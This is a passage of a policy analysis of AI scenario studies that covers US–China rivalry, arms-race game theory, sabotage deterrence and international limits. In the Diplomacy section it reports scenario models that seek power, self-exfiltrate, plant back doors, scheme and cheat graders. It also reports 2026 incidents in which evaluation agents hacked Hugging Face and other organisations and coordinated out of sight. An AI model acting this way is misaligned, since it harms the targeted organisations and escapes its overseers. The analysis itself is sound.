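Chinese open-weight models may not remain an alternative. According to the committees, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and depend on state investment and subsidised computing power. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would soon be outdated. If nobody published better open-weight models, a six-month gap would grow to 18 months within a year, as large as the one in Transformation Economy.

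American restrictions could have a similar effect. Deepfakes prompt them in Big AI, though lawmakers in 2026 worry more about hacking. The committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A general ban would be harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that it could conflict with constitutional protections for free speech.

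The committees also recommend an American open-weight programme with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. Such a programme would protect competition better than restrictions alone, which would send customers back to the few companies that sell closed models. Uren likewise argues that American firms will keep turning to China unless they have a good domestic alternative.

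Takeovers can also remove independent customers. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in August at a $60 billion valuation, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX also has a commercial reason to favor Grok in Cursor.

### The leading companies

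The leading group of AI companies is small, but its members keep overtaking each other, and none is close to the one-year lead that the Centre for Future Generations requires of a clear front-runner. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top two model families in the comparison cited by AKE Group. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, and in November it ranked an OpenAI model second on its Intelligence Index.

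Meta is trying to rejoin them. It introduced Muse Wonder in October 2026, but the model scored 44 on the index, well below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta has had more success attracting users. CNA reported that month that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half. Meta does add competition, but it already had huge social networks and the money for large data centres, so its progress is little evidence that a start-up could do the same.

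Anthropic is a better example of a newcomer, since it started only in 2021. On 19 November 2026, it raised about $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record and ended the day valued at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. A company that can raise so much can pay for many more training runs, so the listing also shows that successful newcomers are already far ahead of today's start-ups.

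Market shares don't show who controls such a company. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its board, and that the trustees aren't allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. The seven co-founders own a separate company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. This makes it easier for Anthropic to put safety before profit when shareholders object, but shareholders could do little if the trustees and founders used their power badly.

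### Could companies defy governments?

In Silicon Blackmail, companies get their way by threatening to withdraw their products. But on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market, and the company could not restore them until 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

An executive order that month also called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information,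 outsiders can't easily tell whether officials treat all companies alike or favour those that please them.

Anthropic did refuse the government in another dispute. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

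Anthropic raised a record sum two months after the appeals ruling despite the dispute, so a large AI company can survive a serious conflict with Washington. But Anthropic did not get the assurances it wanted, and its one clear victory was a court decision that did not depend on its importance to the economy. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to other developers, since they too can change their models.

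These cases are strong evidence that AI companies cannot yet overrule the American federal government. They are much weaker evidence about the EU or individual American states, the governments that face threats in Silicon Blackmail. The EU cannot use American export controls, and a company that left one state would lose far fewer customers than if it left the whole country. The June withdrawal also suggests that foreign customers could lose a model because Washington orders it, even if the company wants to keep serving them. This danger is largely missing from the Centre's story. Transformation Economy comes closer to covering it, since countries' access to the best AI in that scenario sometimes depends on their political alignment.

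American states may soon provide a better test of the threat in Silicon Blackmail. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and took full control of six more states, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress. If several states pass strict rules and the companies keep operating there, the threat will look weak, but it will look much more credible if the companies leave and the states repeal their rules.

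## What would turn US–China rivalry into an AI arms race?

The American government has already made an AI company withdraw its models from the market. In Özcan and colleagues' Arms Race scenario, it goes further by recruiting the leading companies into a secret military project, and China does the same.

An arms race is a contest in which states build up military power mainly because a rival is doing so. Each side wants to be stronger than the other, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and neither feels safe stopping alone. In commercial competition, by contrast, several companies can profit in the same growing market, and those that fall behind lose customers. A government can also want its economy and army to keep a general technological lead without racing for one decisive weapon. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), this was still the dominant view in American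 politics at the end of 2024.

### Four assumptions

The Arms Race scenario rests on four assumptions. First, both governments believe advanced AI will decide which of them is militarily superior. Second, the United States leads, but China is close enough to try to catch up, and each Chinese advance provokes an American countermeasure. Third, nobody can reliably check who is training which models, so neither side trusts the other's promise to stop. Fourth, advanced AI depends on Taiwanese chip factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and American chip designs. Export controls leave China short of computing power, and its own chip industry doesn't catch up.

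The second and fourth assumptions are in tension, because a country that is badly short of chips should fall behind. In the story, China stays close by pooling its companies' computers and stealing American models. If the thefts had failed, the scenario would have looked more like Big AI, in which Chinese developers fall more than a year behind.

### From secret projects to Taiwan

In mid-2026, the leading American company shows the National Security Council a model that can find unknown security flaws in widely used software. The President, worried that a shortage of electricity will let China overtake the United States, brings the three leading AI companies together in government-owned data centres with no internet connection. Only 200 people know about the project, but China soon discovers it. Chinese companies form a consortium with the state and stop publishing their models' weights.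 The Chinese government also orders the chipmaker SMIC to prioritise AI chips over phone chips.

In 2027, China steals the weights of several American models with an insider's help. It catches up by June but has trouble running the models on its own hardware. It also keeps them out of its armed forces in case somebody has tampered with them. The United States retaliates by stopping European companies from selling China chipmaking tools and spare parts. By early 2028, the American project is pulling ahead again. An American cyberattack on the power supply of China's main AI site delays China by another month.

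That July, China's president offers to pause military AI if the United States does too, and links the offer to what China will do about Taiwan. The United States refuses because it can't check whether China would keep its word. In the ending called "Hot War", Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Automated command systems on both sides retaliate within seconds, and Taiwan's leading chip factories explode. When China strikes American data centres, the United States hits Chinese ones and warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

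In "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan and threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the United States halts its secret AI work. The United States gives way. Both sides pause some military programmes, and the EU and several neutral countries send auditors to data centres and chip factories. But the auditors can hardly tell ordinary use of a model from covert training, so governments restrict commercial AI as well, and markets crash. The EU successfully argues that it needs its own advanced AI to do the monitoring, and the world splits into three blocs.

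Both crises begin when China expects to lose. Katzke and Futerman explain that this moment is dangerous because a state whose nuclear weapons could be disabled by a rival's superintelligence has a reason to attack before the rival finishes building it. The leader avoids this risk only if its rival doesn't understand the stakes, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can still win. In the story, China understands the stakes from the beginning, discovers the project within months, and in 2028 loses hope of winning.

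US export controls make a crisis over Taiwan worse. China can no longer buy the most advanced Taiwanese chips, so it has less to lose if a war destroys the factories, while the United States would lose its main supply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to end in war.

### When is racing the best reply?

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose the United States and China each either race to build superintelligence or hold back. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is how much the United States values the outcome, and the second is how much China does. The numbers are illustrative.

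| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

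Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a different game, which they call a trust dilemma. The next table uses their numbers and gives the 2 to the side that races alone, as their argument requires.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each government wants to hold back when the other does, and to race when the other races, then mutual restraint and an arms race are both stable. Neither side can do better by changing course alone. Which one results depends on what each government expects the other to do.

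The value of racing alone has fallen from 12 to 2, and the other values are unchanged. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for putting it so low. The other side might start a war to stop the project. The developer might lose control of an AI that, by assumption, could defeat the armed forces of a great power. And even if the AI stayed under control, the few people directing it would have so much power that American democracy might not survive. Katzke and Futerman are addressing people who want to race because they think superintelligence would be militarily decisive. If those people are right, all three dangers are greater. The argument is much weaker against someone who expects AI to give only a modest advantage, but that person also has less reason to race.

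The table also shows how much trust each side needs to hold back. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both sides from racing.

But this threshold is low partly because, in their table, a country that holds back while its rival races is only one point worse off than if both race. Governments may fear that outcome much more. If it were worth −20 instead of 0, each side would need to be 72% sure that the other would hold back. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could decide to race. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build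 it if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds superintelligence.

### Trading safety for speed

In the tables, a government can only race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be. Each team draws a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

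Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, the team would have won anyway and has only added ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at the best safety level, s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

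The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 1, so a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as by going from the lowest skill to the highest.

| Risk of disaster | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows anyone's skill | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Each team knows its own skill | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everybody knows everybody's skill | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

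Greater enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. Extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because an unskilled and reckless team is then less likely to win. In the Arms Race scenario, governments merge several companies into two national projects but also make the contest more hostile, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Going from five teams with enmity (e) of 0.5 to two teams with e = 1 lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if nobody knows anyone's skill, and leaves it at 67% if everybody knows everyone's.

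Surprisingly, knowing more about a rival's skill can increase the danger in this model. When all skill levels are public, the leader is careful only if the runner-up is far behind. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of just 0.2. Spies who tell each government that the other is close behind could therefore make both more reckless. But the model covers only knowledge about skill, and leaves out the possibility that one side could see the other's precautions and match them, which arms inspectors would try to make possible.

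These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for AI. The model also assumes that somebody will build the AI. In a newer model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), each of two states can pause instead, and can regard a catastrophe as worse than losing the race. In this model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

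Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, depending on the size of the lead and how bad a catastrophe would be. Both states pause if they fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less and are nearly level. The two situations in between are a trust dilemma, like the one in the second table, and one in which the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it. A smaller prize for the winner and moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a mutual pause easier to sustain. By this reasoning, a close race is especially hard to stop, whereas the Arms Race story suggests that a widening lead is more likely to start a war.

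Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, as well as polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence about the views of the few American and Chinese leaders who would decide whether to pause.

### Threatening sabotage

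Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect fear of sabotage to restrain both sides. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI, it would sabotage the project. The state could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Neither state would try to gain dominance this way, because each would expect the other to respond with sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists, because large AI projects are relatively easy to damage.

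A credible threat of sabotage would change the first payoff table. Suppose a state that races alone gets 12 if its project survives and 0 if it is sabotaged. Racing alone is then worth less than holding back once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds one in six, so deterrence could work even if most attacks failed. But the calculation leaves out retaliation, which might deter the saboteur.

MAIM also has to work earlier than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can strike back after it is attacked, but a state that waited until its rival had superintelligence would be too late. It therefore has to judge from the outside how close its rival is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critique published by AI Frontiers, describes this weakness. A false alarm could start a conflict over a harmless training run, and a missed signal would make the threat useless. Better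 algorithms might also move the decisive work to smaller sites that are easier to hide.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain to deter rivals, which would be dangerously unstable. Companies need good security anyway to keep thieves and terrorists from stealing their models, but it would make deterrence more violent. In the Arms Race story, cyberattacks delay China by only a month, and American backup generators limit the damage from China's reply. In "Multipolar World", a nuclear threat finally stops the American project.

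Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply by MAIM's supporters in AI Frontiers, the RAND researchers object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". The supporters see sabotage as self-defence, since a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself be an act of war. They add that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' AI and prepare attacks on data centres because that is their job. This is a good reason to think governments will have the means for sabotage, but it doesn't show that they could use them without starting a war.

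Two of the RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the United States more resilient, so that no rival could gain an overwhelming advantage by reaching AGI first. In the second payoff table, this would raise the payoff from holding back while the other side races. If that payoff rose from 0 to more than 1, holding back would be better whatever the other side did, and neither government would need to trust the other. But if superintelligence could overcome any defence, resilience would not be enough.

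### Signs of a race in 2026

Intelligence agencies have reacted to each other as rivals in an arms race do. Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* reports that in 2024 the Biden administration feared that Chinese spies and soldiers might adopt AI faster, so it ordered American agencies to experiment more aggressively with the latest models. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

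The contracts total at most $800 million, or 8% of the $10 billion that the Centre for Future Generations gives as an example of a big enough project. Private companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in 2026. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers depend on state support, but that doesn't show what the money is for. Neither government has publicly launched a project for decisive military advantage on the scale the Centre describes. But in the first months of the Arms Race scenario, almost no one outside the projects knows about them, so there is no public launch then either.

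The fight over distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, is more open. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) lists six of them: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies say the practice began by late 2024 and believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

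The advisory describes distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' work. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* adds that Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of almost 700 per account.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that some of them have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Both sides could be partly right, because distillation is common but using false accounts to get around a company's restrictions is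 a separate issue.

Distillation resembles the theft in the Arms Race story, because in both cases China closes the gap by using American models. But a company that distils a model learns only from its answers, and only once customers can use it, whereas a thief who steals the weights gets the whole model and can take unreleased versions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China "can never get ahead" by distillation. If he is right, the United States has less reason for alarm, since it could slow China by guarding its models better. China would also be further behind than its models' test scores suggest.

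Chips give the United States stronger leverage over China. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and AP reported in September that American-led restrictions still kept China from some of the world's most advanced technology. Bessent has threatened to sanction companies that distil American models and to add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. The controls have not produced the wide American lead described in Big AI, since the best Chinese models seem to be only months behind. If China could make enough good AI chips for itself, the United States would lose this leverage, and China would have even less reason to protect Taiwan's factories.

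The episode closest to the beginning of the Arms Race story came in December. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret communications. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies do this research only in small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The request followed a discovery that the companies have not made public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed that it is new and valid.

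AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) quotes a joint statement of 5 December in which the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Rivals in an arms race reason the same way, each expecting the other to find whatever it doesn't. An intelligence agency also has an obvious interest in new ways to break codes, and the request would have given the NSA early knowledge of what the companies found.

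But the government's public response was defensive. According to AP's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, and officials urged organisations to switch to stronger encryption. Apple, Google, Microsoft and others backed the call. Anyone can adopt the new standards, including Chinese companies, so a quick switch would make the discovery less useful as a weapon. If the NSA had mainly wanted to exploit the weakness, it would have had good reason to keep quiet.

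### Does China want to win the same race?

An arms race needs two sides, and China may be more interested in using AI throughout its economy than in reaching superintelligence first. Özcan and colleagues assume this in Take-off, where the Communist Party sees industrial dominance as the way to global influence. This strategy would prioritize factories, robots and cheap models over one enormous training run. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI increased a country's power gradually, as it spread through the economy, other states could probably keep up, and no one would gain a decisive advantage.

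Chinese officials describe their aims in similar terms. The Foreign Ministry answered the September advisory by calling for AI development that is open and benefits everyone. Official statements are weak evidence of a government's secret plans, and the behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. They still publish the weights of strong models, which American businesses can download. A state preparing a secret military advantage would be unlikely to allow this, and in the Arms Race story the Chinese companies stop publishing as soon as the state project begins. A similar halt in reality would be an important warning sign, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

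There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion. An industrial strategy could also strengthen the armed forces without superintelligence. In the Arms Race story, China's advantages are electricity, manufacturing and drones, and an industrial strategy would build up all three.

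The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Wu's announcement to argue that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. But Wu runs a company that sells cloud computing, and American executives make similar promises to investors. If each country treats the other's corporate ambitions as a military plan, commercial competition can turn into an arms race that neither government wanted.

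Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that talk of a race helps to create it. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman think these calls give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. A Chinese leader who took such statements seriously might start a state project, which American officials could then cite as proof that they had been right.

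In the trust dilemma, this talk lowers each side's estimate that the other will hold back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, it would have to push that estimate below 11% to start a race. If governments dread being the only one to hold back, and so need to be 72% sure that the other side will too, much milder rhetoric could be enough. The argument does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race even if they trusted each other completely. It would also fail if China were already racing in secret, since American politicians would then be describing a real race. The modest Pentagon contracts of 2025 fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's view better, because by then Americans had been talking about a Manhattan Project for months without publicly funding anything like one.

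### Could an arms race start without automated research?

The Centre for Future Generations rules out an arms race without automated AI R&D, which makes sense if the countries are racing to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think AI could be militarily decisive only if it improved extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up or interfere.

But the Centre's own story doesn't fit the rule well. The American President launches the secret project because AI has become good at hacking and China is close behind. China's leaders aren't frightened by projections that AI might soon improve itself without much human help until 2028, two years into the race. The events of 2026 also suggest that the rule is too strict. The NSA took an interest in cryptography research because of what AI can already do to codes, while METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, which is still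 below the Centre's threefold threshold for automated research.

States have raced to build battleships and missiles that could not improve themselves. Governments could likewise race for better cyberweapons, drones and codebreaking without expecting any of them to bring a lasting victory. Even a mistaken fear of being behind can be enough to drive a race, as in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles.

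Dropping the rule would add 42 combinations to the Centre's 210, all with an escalating rivalry but no automated AI R&D. None of the five scenarios covers this kind of future. Plateau comes closest, but in that scenario the two governments lose interest in an AI arms race. A slower race could last for decades and cause harm through repeated cyberattacks and crises over Taiwan, even if superintelligence never arrived.

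## What would lead states to agree on limits to AI?

The United States and China would agree on limits only if their leaders feared advanced AI at least as much as they fear each other. They would also need a way to check that the other side was keeping its promises. In the Diplomacy scenario, an accident creates that fear, but the two presidents make their bargain before the means of checking is ready.

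### From a rogue agent to a bargain

In Özcan and colleagues' story, trial-and-error training makes AI much more capable but also teaches it to cheat its graders, as in Plateau, while safety methods improve slowly. In 2026, one company reports in a paper that a model it sells developed a tendency to seek power and almost copied itself to an outside server. The paper alarms researchers, but few politicians hear about it.

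An AI incident changes politics in late 2027. In September, a US government testing body lets the fictional company FrontierAI release an agent called Nova. Months earlier, while helping engineers with the company's security, Nova had secretly built back doors into internal systems. After the release, a customer repeatedly tells it to make quick money from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of its back doors, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts running scams. It makes about $140,000 before FrontierAI and US Cyber Command shut it down.

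The sum involved is tiny, but the event is a warning shot, an AI incident that does limited harm but shows that worse is possible. The President asks American companies to pause deployments. In early 2028, governments meet in Washington, where they pool money for alignment research and start planning a monitoring agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. After the summit, companies go back to building more capable models.

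Limits come only after a second shock. In February 2029, EthosAI, the most cautious American developer, announces that it can't safely release its newest model. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to get around the safeguards, but a single success might help terrorists build a biological weapon. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would need 14 attempts for an even chance of getting through. EthosAI asks both governments to ban such models, including those that companies use only internally.

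The two presidents agree to much less. They stop their companies from releasing more capable models, tighten security at data centres and ban open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, but both countries keep developing models in private. Each can see what the other's companies release, but not what they train. The agreement therefore covers what is easy to check and does not address one of EthosAI's main fears, that people could lose control of a model during training.

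### Two endings and a milder version

In "Licensed Utopia", FrontierAI discovers in October 2029 how to tell whether a model is being deceptive. Six months later, researchers can reliably stop models from scheming by having older, aligned models check newer ones. The United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a treaty only after these advances, in late 2031. Companies with a licence may develop models up to a capability limit, which members review every year and can raise by supermajority. The companies accept inspections and pay a 25% AI tax, and members share the revenue according to population and need. World economic growth reaches 7% a year, though a few licensed companies become very powerful.

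In "Unstable Pause", alignment research falls behind. The best models no longer reason in readable text. Companies can't release them, so outside researchers can study only weaker ones. Engineers propose chips that monitor training, but a country might remove the monitoring or secretly make chips without it. In 2031, FrontierAI persuades a new President to allow a 12-month trial of AI researchers in secure government data centres. China begins its own trial within days, and generals on both sides treat the trials as a sprint.

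The endings of "Licensed Utopia" and "Unstable Pause" differ more because of a technical discovery than because of diplomacy. In "Licensed Utopia", researchers solve the hardest part of alignment before the treaty, so the treaty only has to spread their solution. In "Unstable Pause", states need limits on development far more but never agree on any. The two presidents make a deal, but it falls well short of the Centre's threshold for a multilateral agreement.

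"Augmented Growth", a scenario from the Government Office for Science, involves a milder form of cooperation than a treaty like the one in "Licensed Utopia". By 2030, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and international standards keep AI systems mostly secure. The scenario is strongest on security and global cooperation. Standards require less of states than a treaty would, because a company can usually meet them and still build a more capable model. The scenario is more hopeful than the office's general outlook, in which global competition continues, with separate American and Chinese spheres of influence.

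### The agent incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 tested the first half of the Diplomacy scenario. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

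Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic searched 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta blamed a misconfigured test for a break-in by its Muse AI. In September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

In one cross-border case in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, Information Age reported. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

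The harm at Hugging Face was limited, as in the Nova story, and the agents broke rules in pursuit of a goal. The break-in also had a political effect. Guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* thought it had reached people who had not been moved by years of talk about extinction, partly because the public was already angry about data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, and Australia was considering tougher rules.

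But President Trump called the demand for a slowdown a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk. By early December, the incidents had led to hearings, bills and a lawsuit, but no agreement between states. In the Diplomacy story, the President follows public opinion and quickly turns a domestic scandal into a summit. The events of 2026 suggest that whether a scandal leads to a summit depends heavily on who is President. They also show why a warning shot may stay a domestic matter. Americans could take the Hugging Face case to their own courts and Congress. Australia had a stronger reason to want international rules, but it has little influence over how an American company trains its models.

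Five months is a short time for diplomacy, however. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took ten months to sign a partial ban on nuclear tests, even though they had already been negotiating about testing for years. A warning shot isn't enough by itself, but it could help if negotiators already had a draft agreement and a way to verify compliance.

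### Summits and talks

Governments have forums for discussing AI, but none has the power to limit it. The AI summits, from Bletchley Park in 2023 to New Delhi in February 2026, have produced no binding limits on development. The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create an international scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence, and governments can use the dialogue to compare policies, but neither has the power to inspect data centres.

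China also wants a new international body on AI. Its top diplomat said in 2026 that Beijing was "accelerating the establishment of a global AI cooperation organization", according to a CNBC report cited in Semafor's *View*. Such an organisation could give more countries a say in AI policy, but it would do little to restrain the leading developers unless the United States joined.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in July 2026. Reuters later reported that the Chinese side had defended distillation in those talks as a standard technique, so at least part of the discussion concerned a commercial dispute. The two countries' clearest common position on military AI dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement concerned how AI is used, and it neither required inspections nor restricted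 what either country could build.

### Slowing down alone

A company could slow down without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for slower progress in capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He considers this a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

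Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks it doesn't go far enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not promised to wait.

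Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October. The filing makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it means the announcement was less of a new concession than the headlines suggested.

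Amodei hopes that good practices will spread. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him advising new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Other companies then take more interest in that practice. This may work when a practice demands little of a company, but a company that delays its best model for a year risks losing its lead, even if recruits approve of the delay.

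Amodei also wants laws. One proposal would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, while Anthropic's own experiment lasts 14 days. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties.

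### Two designs for an agreement

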